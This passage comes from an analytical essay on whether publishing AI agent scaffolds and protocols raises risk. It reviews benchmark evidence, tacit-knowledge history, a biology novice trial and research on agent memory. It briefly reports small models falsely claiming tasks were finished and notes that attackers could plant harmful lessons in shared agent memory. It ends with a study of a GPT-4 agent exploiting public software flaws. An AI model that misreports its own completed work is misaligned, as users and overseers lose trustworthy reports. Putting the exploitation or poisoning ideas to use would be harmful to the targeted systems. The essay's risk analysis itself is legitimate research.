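When *b* and *h* are equal, the sign depends only on whether *B* is larger than *H*, as the commenter said. When they differ, easy reinvention can reverse it. The table shows this with made-up figures, setting *B* at 10 and *H* at 6.

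| Share that would happen anyway (invented) | Benefit left | Harm left | Net effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the benefit, half of the harm | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| 80% of the benefit, half of the harm | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Half of the benefit, 80% of the harm | 5 | 1.2 | +3.8 |

The reply therefore fails as a general rule, and whether it holds in a given case depends on who can do without the publication. Safety researchers can usually program. If they are the main beneficiaries and the main misusers can't program, the second row is more accurate, and easy reinvention counts against publishing. If the likely misusers are capable engineers and the beneficiaries are ordinary users who need a safer starting point, the third row is more accurate.

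Christiano's argument points towards the third row. He thinks people who work with language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so publishing such information mostly informs outsiders, including policymakers. But he is weighing the harm of faster AI progress, which comes mainly from experts. When the harm is fraud, the outsiders who learn from publication include some of the people who commit it.

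Some benefits of publishing an agent would also remain almost unchanged if other researchers could easily write their own. If ten researchers each write an agent, they can't easily compare the models they test, because their results depend partly on how well each of them writes prompts. A single shared agent solves that problem. Another commenter suggested that Broadley publish the tests without the agent, which would let researchers share tasks but still leave each of them with a different agent. Broadley eventually released his agent as part of METR's public materials for testing agents.

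Reinvention also affects how much the decision to publish matters. If 99% of both the benefit and the harm would happen anyway, publishing has only a hundredth of the net effect it would have without reinvention. A major effort to suppress the protocol would then achieve very little, and its publisher could claim very little credit for making anyone safer.

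## How much of an agent's ability comes from the method

The argument that publication is harmless also depends on the claim that the model, not the scaffold, determines what an agent can do. If that is right, someone who copies a better method but keeps the same model gains little, however hard the method was to invent.

A model can't act without a scaffold, so some of an agent's ability comes from the method. But anyone can already get a basic agent loop, so the effect of publishing a protocol on risk depends on how much a better scaffold adds to that loop.

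### Separating the model from the scaffold

Researchers measure a scaffold's effect by giving one model the same tasks under different scaffolds. They measure a model's effect by keeping the scaffold and changing the model. Judging which matters more requires both comparisons, because a ten-point gain from a scaffold is large next to a five-point gain from a new model but small next to a fifty-point gain.

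Published scores often allow neither comparison, because different teams test their models in different scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects examples of how misleading this can be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of software-repair problems in SWE-agent, a scaffold for that kind of work, and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold called HAL Generalist. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively. Someone who saw only Sonnet's result in HAL Generalist and GPT-5's in SWE-agent would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 was the better model. The two scaffolds differ in many ways, so the results don't show which feature made the difference.

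Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, which includes writing better prompts, adding tools and improving the scaffold. A test score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, since more elicitation might raise it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests AI models, and its paper *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how far it could rise with more engineering. If existing models have a lot of ability that nobody has yet elicited, known as an overhang, a good published method could make it available to many people at once.

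Eliciting a model's abilities takes skilled labour. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main paper on long tasks. Someone who copies the finished scaffold avoids that work, but whether this matters depends on how much the tuning improved performance.

### Makers' scaffolds against simple ones

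In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI optimise for their own models, outperform generic scaffolds. It compared the models' time horizons in each scaffold. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop of actions and results. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that calls the model several times before each action to suggest a strategy, propose actions and rate the proposals.

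Neither company's scaffold did clearly better than the one METR compared it with. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Codex did worse, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

METR also checked whether Claude Code had run short of tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, but raising its limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary estimate. Other explanations are harder to rule out. People normally use Codex and Claude Code interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help when there was no user. METR also thought that GPT-5-Codex, a related OpenAI model, might use Codex better than GPT-5 does. The results make a very large advantage unlikely for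 these two models but don't rule out a moderate one.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a similar comparison on AI research and development tasks. It covers Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code, each in Claude Code, in its maker's scaffold and in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with many models. Each model's best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 across scaffolds, and the ranking of the models never changed. Kimi's average score was 0.055 higher in its maker's scaffold than in Claude Code, but it was also 0.046 higher in OpenCode, so a special fit between Kimi and its maker's scaffold can explain only a little of the gain.

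There are exceptions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* lists Grok 4 as scoring 14 to 16 points higher on a set of software-repair problems with the scaffold made by its developer, xAI, than with SWE-agent.

Developers can also train a model to do what a scaffold would otherwise make it do. Guo and colleagues describe training a model to plan, use tools, check its work and recover from errors. Someone who copies a published scaffold gains less from it if their model already does these things.

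This may partly explain why the gap on software tasks has narrowed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares the strongest model in a basic scaffold with the strongest agent outside developers had built. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model in a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. Results with basic and better scaffolds have since begun to converge, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the test has become too easy, or scaffold builders haven't yet caught up with the latest models.

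### Why a scaffold can explain only 0.3% of the results

The most striking evidence that scaffolds hardly matter comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open-weight models on 642 software tasks in three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent, the research system of roughly 100 lines, gives the model a single tool for running commands. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

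| Model | Tasks solved in mini-swe-agent | In Pi | In OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success and failure. The model explained 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the remainder was variation between individual runs.

The three models all solve most of the tasks, so they differ little here, and the 2.7% doesn't show that the choice of model hardly matters. The shares depend heavily on which models are included. In a rough recalculation from the pass rates in the table, removing Inkling lowers the model's share to about 0.06% and the scaffold's to about 0.03%. Adding a hypothetical fourth model that solves 10% of the tasks in every scaffold raises the model's share to about two-thirds.

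The scaffold's share also depends on which scaffolds were compared. All three work reasonably well, and including one that failed to return error messages to the model would probably have raised the share. The 0.3% therefore applies to a choice among competent scaffolds for tasks that these models can mostly do.

Even so, the result gives some evidence of what people gain by copying a scaffold. For the two stronger models, a public scaffold of about 100 lines did roughly as well as much larger ones. The choice of scaffold mattered most for Inkling, the weakest model, which solved 21 of the 51 hardest tasks in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. Across the three scaffolds, Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45 of those tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44.

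### The same success at a different price

Scaffolds can differ much more in cost than in success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, for a total of 300 trials. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the other two. With only 50 tasks, the two-point gap could easily be chance, and even the eight-point gap is borderline. Switching models within the same scaffold changed the pass rate by 4 to 10 points.

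But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each task it solved (about 1.15 million versus 28,000 with Qwen). The two took a similar number of steps, so the difference probably comes from longer prompts at each step and from the scaffolds' different ways of counting tokens. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain.

The three scaffolds also failed differently. When Goose couldn't solve a task, it usually stopped. OpenHands more often submitted plausible but wrong answers or ran out of steps, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Two agents with the same pass rate can therefore need different amounts of supervision.

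The pattern also appears outside programming. *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports that the choice among three scaffolds had a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work and a substantial effect on how long it took. No scaffold produced the best work with both models in the comparison.

Lower costs can let someone running many agents accomplish more, because the savings can fund more attempts or longer ones. In AISI's tests of cyber skills, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A scaffold that needs fewer tokens could bring some of those tasks within reach of a smaller budget. AISI cautions that it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and that models differ in how well they use a larger budget.

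AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a direct test of a better scaffold for cyber tasks. In two weeks of concentrated work, AISI improved one model's instructions and tools and changed the agent's design to suit longer tasks. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold needed about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one did to reach a 25% success rate. AISI still often tests models with a simple scaffold and a token limit so that it can compare them, and it acknowledges that this understates what they could do.

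### When the scaffold limits memory

A scaffold makes a much larger difference when it determines what the model can remember. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a player must work out unfamiliar games by playing them. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test and is a different organisation from ARC Evals, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the first, for $26,000, and 99.9% in the second, for $19,000.

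The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. If the model leaves a rule of the game out of its notes, it may have to work the rule out again. The higher score came from ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which lets the model build on its earlier work by preserving its reasoning between requests and shortening the conversation when it grows long.

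Extra reasoning did not make up for the memory lost in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Astra presumably had little reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the gain probably came from keeping the conversation itself.

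OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and automatic shortening, Sol completed all six levels of one game, whereas no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the official test understated its model's ability, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

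However, the model mattered at least as much as the memory. TNW notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored about 55 points more than Sol. The Provider Adapter added another 37 points to Astra's score.

These results show that a valuable method can fit in one sentence, such as advice to turn on two settings. A reader who already rents the model could follow that advice at once, but it wouldn't help someone whose model can't use those features.

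### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

A better model plausibly needs less help from its scaffold. Starace registered this prediction before running an experiment on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. He tested five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop, the second made the model write a plan and then carry it out, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

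The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. It leaves out runs spoiled by a faulty connection to Anthropic's service.

| Model | Gap on easier questions | Gap on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the Claude models behaved as Starace had predicted. On the harder ones, Opus, the strongest of them, had the largest gap between scaffolds, answering 56% correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5 is also a leading model, yet the choice of scaffold made little difference to its results at either level of difficulty.

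The 28-point gap for Opus on the harder questions falls to 14 points if the spoiled runs count as failures. The ReAct loop also had a web browser instead of the other two scaffolds' search tool, and it had no text editor. The two scaffolds with the same tools had similar estimated effects on Opus, so the tools could account for much of the gap that seems to come from planning. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money. A scaffold that makes a model plan may help less when the model already reasons at length on its own.

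*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also reports poor results for ReAct, which was the worst scaffold for all three models on 15 simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.667 to 0.400, but that is a difference of only four tasks, and chance alone could move a score by about two. METR's ReAct loop, however, had matched Claude Code on software tasks, so a scaffold's name and general design are poor guides to how well it will do on a different kind of work.

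A model's strength also doesn't fully predict how sensitive it is to the scaffold. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measures how well four models follow banking conduct rules in five scaffolds. Average scores across the models are similar for each scaffold, from 87.3% to 92.1%, but these averages hide some large differences. One Qwen model ranged from 82.1% to 93.6% depending on the scaffold, while one DeepSeek model showed no detectable effect. The evidence that the scaffold's effect really differs between models is only suggestive.

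### Small models that stop too soon

The largest effects appear in very small models. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a scaffold for models that run on an ordinary consumer graphics card and compares it with three existing scaffolds on 18 tasks, such as cleaning data, fixing a bug or writing a literature review. Each score below is an average on a scale from 0 to 1, and model size is in billions of parameters.

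| Model size | Mingbird | Best of the other scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.821 | 0.271 |
| 4 billion | 0.876 | 0.801 |
| 12 billion | 0.906 | 0.772 |
| 35 billion | 0.941 | 0.896 |

In the other scaffolds, the smallest model often failed because it stopped soon after starting, not because it got a hard step wrong. Of its 54 runs, 53 ended within two minutes and 31 scored zero, although it had at least 90 minutes for each task. Small models also tend to report that they have finished when the required file doesn't exist. Mingbird checks the working folder and rejects those reports.

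Wang and Huang measured how much these checks helped on 18 other tasks. The smallest model averaged 0.861 with all six checks on and 0.710 with five of them off. Adding an instruction to verify every required file did not close the gap between Mingbird and the other scaffolds, so someone copying the method would need the code that performs the checks as well as the instruction. Most of the other features that Wang and Huang tested one at a time either were never triggered or had no measurable benefit.

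Wang and Huang wrote both the scaffold and the tasks, and most of the rival scaffolds were meant for large cloud models, so the comparison probably overstates Mingbird's advantage. Mingbird had a similar advantage with a second small model from a different family (0.779 against 0.239), so the result is less likely to be peculiar to one model.

A more elaborate scaffold isn't always better. In Starace's experiment, Claude Haiku answered 22.6% of the easier questions with the scaffold that made it plan first, the worst of its three results at that level.

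### Why a simple scaffold can add ability

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. For example, a driver with a map of one-way streets might want to know whether any route leads from one place to another. If a model can tell only whether a single street leads from one place to another, a scaffold can still solve the whole problem. It keeps a list of the places reached so far, asks the model whether a street leads from any of them to a place not yet listed, and adds each new place until it reaches the destination or finds no more places to add.

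Each question is easy, but the model may be unable to do the complete search. Finding a route in such a map is among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic computer can solve with very little memory. Under standard assumptions, a language model with a fixed number of layers and only a short chain of reasoning can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Most theorists believe that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰. If they are right, no amount of training can enable such a model to do the scaffold's search on every map.

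Gai and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. They put a 1.7-billion-parameter model in a scaffold that called it 85 times per competition mathematics problem, and the model solved 43.6% of the problems. When they trained the same model to imitate the scaffold's transcripts in a single pass, its accuracy levelled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap. In a separate arithmetic experiment, a longer chain of reasoning was enough.

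This suggests that a stronger model needs less help with a given task but may need it again when the task gets harder. That would fit Opus's results on GAIA, where the scaffold mattered little on the easier questions and a great deal on the harder ones. It would also fit the near-identical scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the stronger models could do nearly all the tasks. The theory doesn't predict how large the effect will be for any particular agent, and it can't explain why GPT-5.5 was so much less sensitive to the scaffold than Opus.

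### What a copied method adds

Someone using a frontier model usually gains little success on software tasks by copying another general-purpose scaffold, because they can already use a short public loop or the model maker's own scaffold. A copied method may still save them a lot of money, and it can raise success sharply if their current scaffold discards something the model needs, as the Standard harness did on ARC-AGI-3. A short note that identifies such a bottleneck and how to remove it may help them more than a large, polished framework.

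Someone with a small model can gain much more, provided the method suits that model. In Wang and Huang's tests, a 2-billion-parameter model in Mingbird scored about the same as a 4-billion-parameter model in the best rival scaffold, so copying the method helped roughly as much as moving up one model size. Anyone whose computer can run the larger model could get much of the same improvement by downloading it instead, so the method matters most to people with weak hardware.

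A scaffold can make a small model keep working, check its files and combine steps it can already do, but it can't make up for every skill the model lacks. Wang and Huang's tasks were ordinary office and programming work, so a high score on them is no evidence that the same agent could carry out a difficult cyberattack.

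## What operational experience adds and whether it can be copied too

Someone who copies a protocol gets the steps for building an agent but not the experience of running one. Defenders of publication can also argue that agents work reliably only when experienced people run them, and that a copier can't quickly get that experience elsewhere. If so, a copier would start far behind the people who wrote the protocol, and publishing it would give away less than it seems to.

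Copiers' having less operational experience makes publication safe only if it also makes them less dangerous. That is plausible for criminals, who need the agent to work. But inexperience makes well-meaning owners more dangerous, because they are more likely to cause accidents.

### What the copier has not learned

Operational experience includes the builder's know-how, the agent's stored memory and skills, and an organisation's routines for permissions, monitoring and recovery. Some of these are much easier to copy than others.

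Builders learn from watching agents fail, for example which instructions a model tends not to follow and how to get it out of a loop of failed commands. Much of this knowledge is never written down. ARC Evals treated such knowledge as sensitive in 2023, when it withheld its notes on its agents' weaknesses.

The agent's stored memory and skills are the easiest part to copy because they are text, like the email instructions that the Bau Lab's agents wrote for themselves.

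An organisation's routines determine who may grant an agent access and to what, who reads its logs, and how to restore anything it damages. When the UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 logs from its tests of nine models, for example, it found that one model had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. Counting those refusals as failures in the pass rate made the model look less capable than it might have been. A checklist can describe these routines, but an organisation still needs backups and people with time to read thousands of logs.

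### Lasers that would not work

The idea that documents leave out essential skill is much older than AI agents. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the term "tacit knowledge", and the sociologist Harry Collins did a classic study of how it spreads.

In 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built or were building TEA lasers, a kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. He reports in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he had spoken to had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories succeeded through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved from a laboratory that already had one. Many had to go back or call again after a first visit. Another British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

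In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains one cause of failure. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laboratory knew to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

This is good evidence that a diagram can omit something crucial without its author noticing. But the missing knowledge could have been written down, since a warning to keep the wire short fits in one sentence. Some scientists also held things back on purpose, answering visitors' questions but volunteering nothing, because they feared that larger laboratories would use their ideas. An author who wants readers to succeed can do better. Collins mentions a later article that listed even the manufacturers' part numbers, though one American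 laboratory still began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements.

Instructions can also make a job seem harder than it is. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes, got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, and found this impossible. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both versions worked. Experimenting may therefore serve a copier better than following a document faithfully, and it costs far less with an AI agent than with a laser.

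Missing know-how can delay people for years. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, which Western scientists took twenty years to repeat. Collins attributes the delay partly to a lack of tacit knowledge.

### Weapons programmes

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the strongest version of the argument. It argues that people can copy explicit knowledge but have to re-create tacit knowledge, unless they work for a long time alongside someone who has it. There is no general reason to expect re-creating it to be easier than creating it was.

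The history of nuclear weapons partly bears this out. According to the version of the article that MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the first American plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet team took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. Britain's bomb took five years, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American one. An American official said that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try" when Pakistan reportedly struggled with a design it had received from China.

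These delays don't measure the value of tacit knowledge alone, because each country also had to produce the nuclear material, and some gave the work more money and urgency than others. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves point out, as contrary evidence, that the first test by every country other than the United States seems to have worked. The American designers who stressed the importance of personal judgement also had an incentive to do so, because they acquired that judgement through nuclear tests and many of them opposed a test ban.

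Designing a weapon on paper may take much less experience than building one that works. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment in which an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of the subject, to design a bomb from unclassified sources. The gap between a design and a working product is much narrower for an AI agent, because the design can be the program itself.

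People can also buy equipment that does what once required skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this "black boxing", and their main example is the computer, which replaced rooms full of people doing calculations. They think black boxing makes weapons easier to build but doesn't remove the need for experienced staff. A good scaffold is also a black box. Someone who copies Wang and Huang's Mingbird benefits from its file checks without having learned why they are needed.

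In a similar debate about biological weapons, an editorial in Nature quotes researchers who think tacit knowledge may be "an important limiting factor" for unskilled people trying to exploit new science. They also want policymakers to track changes in what is possible, which suggests they don't expect any such barrier to be permanent.

### A trial with novices

The laser and weapons studies look back at a few cases, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no AI tools, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that screen for dangerous requests.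 Nobody gave either group technical help.

Five of the 76 people who had only internet access completed the three core tasks (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had language models (5.2%). The difference could easily be due to chance. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to a model made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced success somewhat or more than doubled it.

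So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If model access had doubled the odds of success on the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with access to models tended to get further than those without. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a higher share of the people with access completed the step in 21 of them.

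The most relevant result for protocols is that about 94% of all participants failed at the core tasks despite having the internet's written guides and videos. The trial also shows that it is hard to predict which skills a novice will lack. Hong and colleagues had expected growing human cells to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In a different task, models frequently chose the wrong DNA fragments and chemicals. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer.

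The trial is an imperfect analogy for building agents. Its participants had to do the physical work themselves, and some attempts took days, whereas a language model can write and debug an agent's scaffold within minutes. The models they used are also now more than a year old. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues supplied a laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to find. Overall, the trial probably overstates how much inexperience would hold back someone building an agent.

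It also measured only whether people succeeded, so it can't show how often a novice who gets an agent running will cause an accident with it.

### Experience that is already text

An agent's stored experience is explicit knowledge, not tacit knowledge in the traditional sense. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, using a definition from Spinardi and MacKenzie, describes explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols and pass on impersonally, for example in "written documents or computer files". An agent's memory and skill files fit this definition, so anyone who copies them immediately gets what the agent may have taken months to collect.

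Some developers want agents to share such lessons routinely. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), a draft proposal from the company Mozilla.ai, says that agents keep rediscovering the same failures. It proposes a system called cq that would store each lesson as a short piece of text, with details of where it came from and how many agents had confirmed it. An agent that hit an error could search the store for a fix. After a long session, an agent's owner could ask it to review its mistakes and propose lessons worth keeping.

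This would turn part of the builder's know-how into text too. A developer who spends 40 minutes on an obscure configuration problem may never write down the answer, but an agent reviewing the session could draft it for approval. The lesson would be useful well beyond one product because, by Wilson's count, more than 30 agent platforms support the same format for skills.

The proposal would also keep some lessons private, because it has separate stores for one agent, one organisation and the public. A lesson that a graphics library lacks a certain shape is useful to any programmer, so it could go into the public store. A lesson that one company's database needs a 30-second time limit instead of the usual five would stay in the company's store. Lessons could leave that store only after reviewers had approved them and removed company details. The experience that gives an organisation its greatest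 advantage may therefore be the least likely to be copied. It would also be less useful to most people who copied it, although someone planning to attack that company might value it highly.

Shared lessons create their own risk, because an attacker could plant false or harmful ones. Wilson proposes automatic filters, human review and independent confirmation to catch them. But the proposal is exploratory and includes no tests of whether shared lessons improve agents.

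### Whether stored experience helps

The evidence that agents learn reliably from their own notes is weak. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two published methods on web-browsing tasks. In both, a model writes lessons into a memory after each task, and the scaffold supplies some or all of them to the agent in later tasks. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful attempts, while ReasoningBank saves more general lessons from both successes and failures.

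Without memory, an agent running on GPT-5-mini completed 54.8% of the 812 tasks in WebArena. It completed 54.1% with Agent Workflow Memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank. Even ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 percentage points could be chance.

The tasks in that test ran roughly from easy to hard. When Ye and colleagues shuffled them, ReasoningBank lowered the success rate by 4.5 points instead of raising it. Real users don't sort their requests by difficulty, so the shuffled result is probably closer to ordinary use. Memory also made results less consistent between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons across three sets of tasks, because early chance events could change what the agent wrote down and affect everything that followed.

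Some of the lessons were wrong for the agent's situation. For example, the memory often contained advice to use an API, a connection meant for programs, when the agent could use only a web browser. Ye and colleagues gave the model that wrote the lessons a clearer description of the agent's environment, feedback from that environment and the criteria for success. This recovered only 31% of what the agent had lost in the shuffled tests.

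These results weaken the claim that a copier can catch up by taking an experienced agent's memory. The copier would also take the agent's mistakes, and a lesson that was right on one machine could be wrong on another. The results also weaken the claim that a copier without the memory is far behind. If notes from several hundred tasks change performance by between −4.5 and +1.5 points, a copier without them isn't missing much.

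Neither conclusion applies to every kind of memory. Ye and colleagues mostly tested one small model, and stronger models may write better lessons. They also didn't test copying a memory from one agent to another. An exact procedure, like the Bau Lab's for a particular email service, may be far more dependable than a general lesson a model draws from a failed attempt. Ye and colleagues also gave the memory writer the true outcome of each task. Agents in ordinary use often don't have that information, so lessons from everyday work could be even less reliable.

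### When the model brings the know-how

A newer model can also make old experience unnecessary. On 684 of the WebArena tasks, an earlier agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.7% without ReasoningBank and 53.9% with it. The agent that Ye and colleagues built on GPT-5-mini scored 55.3% with no memory. They had also improved the scaffold, so the gain may not come entirely from the model. Still, a copier with the newer model and scaffold would have started slightly ahead of someone who had the older agent and its lessons.

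Models can also supply the builder's know-how. A programmer whose agent keeps repeating a failed command can show the log to a coding agent and ask for a fix. Builders can also automate some of the trial and error by having a program generate many versions of a prompt or scaffold, score each on test tasks and keep the best. In principle, this could replace some of the skilled work that METR put into tuning its scaffolds.

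All of this works best for failures that a builder can see. A crash produces an error message and a weak prompt produces a low score, but an agent with far too much access to its owner's files produces neither, and may work perfectly for months before it deletes something important. An automatic search will not favour a cautious scaffold unless one of its tests includes something the agent should leave alone. Models and automatic searches are therefore likely to close the gap in performance sooner than the gap in safety, unless somebody asks them to look for dangers.

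### Three people with the same document

Suppose a novice, a programmer and a team with a year of logs all receive the same protocol and use the same model. Each gives an agent 100 jobs of 50 steps each. For simplicity, one failed step ruins the job. The three differ only in what they know about prompts, tools and recovery from errors, which affects how reliably their agents complete each step. If a fraction *p* of steps succeed, the chance of finishing a job is *p*⁵⁰. Suppose one failed job in 20 does some damage, such as deleting a file. These figures are invented.

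| Copier | Steps that succeed | Jobs finished | Jobs failed | Failures that do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 97% | 22 | 78 | 3.9 |
| Programmer | 99% | 61 | 39 | 2.0 |
| Team with a year of logs | 99.8% | 90 | 10 | 0.5 |

With a difference of less than three percentage points at each step, the team finishes about four times as many jobs as the novice. This supports the claim that experience matters, at least for long jobs. Real agents can often recover from a failed step, which would narrow the gap.

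If all three want to commit fraud, the novice's inexperience protects the public, because 78 of the 100 attempts fail. But inexperience is dangerous when all three just want help with their email, because the novice has about eight times as many damaging failures as the team. The true difference is probably larger, since the team has backups and someone watching the logs, while the novice may not notice the damage until it is too late to undo.

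How much an attacker's inexperience protects potential victims depends on the crime. An agent that finishes 22% of its jobs has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Someone sending fraudulent messages to thousands of strangers can fail most of the time and still succeed, since each failure uses little more than computing time. Inexperience is a much greater obstacle to an intruder who has one chance before the victim notices. An incompetent attacker can also do unintended harm, for example by starting an agent and then losing track of it.

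The gap between the three copiers shrinks as the novice and the programmer gain experience, but some copiers lose more than others while learning. A fraudster can learn from failures that mostly waste other people's time, while a well-meaning novice may learn to keep backups by losing the only copy of something.

Attackers and innocent users also need different parts of the team's experience. A fraudster wants the know-how, skills and memory that help an agent finish its work, which text files and better models increasingly supply. The fraudster may not care about permissions that protect other people's data, although any agent running for months needs some monitoring and recovery. An innocent user needs access limits, backups and a habit of checking what the agent has done, all of which anyone copying the protocol has to set up and maintain.

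So leaving operational advice out of a protocol doesn't always make it safer. Omitting tricks for keeping an agent running longer might slow an attacker, at least until a better model supplies them. But an attacker would barely be hindered if the protocol left out the advice to keep a backup, and novices would be more likely to lose files permanently.

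## Whether public methods help attackers more than defenders

Attackers and defenders in computer security often want the same part of a protocol, unlike fraudsters and innocent users, who want different parts. An agent that finds a flaw in a program can help a criminal break in or help the program's maintainers repair it. Both sides already use agents, and some of their results are public, so computer security has better evidence than most fields about who gains from a published method.

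Attackers and defenders both need a capable model and the skill to direct it, as well as the method. Attackers also need the intent to do harm, and defenders need permission to change the software. The effect of publishing the method therefore depends on what each side lacked. Publication could let attackers act at once if they lacked only the method, but it would change little if they also lacked a good enough model.

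### A 91-line agent

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested whether an agent could exploit software flaws that were public but that many users had not yet patched. They chose 15 flaws, more than half rated high or critical severity, and ran every test on isolated copies of the software. Their agent used a standard ReAct loop from LangChain and had 91 lines of code, including debugging code.

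When the GPT-4 agent could read the public description of each flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts, and 40% of all attempts succeeded. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one flaw, although it correctly identified five. The agent therefore depended heavily on someone else finding and describing the flaw first.

Nine other models, eight of them open-weight, exploited none of the flaws when run in the same scaffold. The limiting factor in early 2024 was therefore the model, and only OpenAI's customers had access to one that could exploit the flaws.

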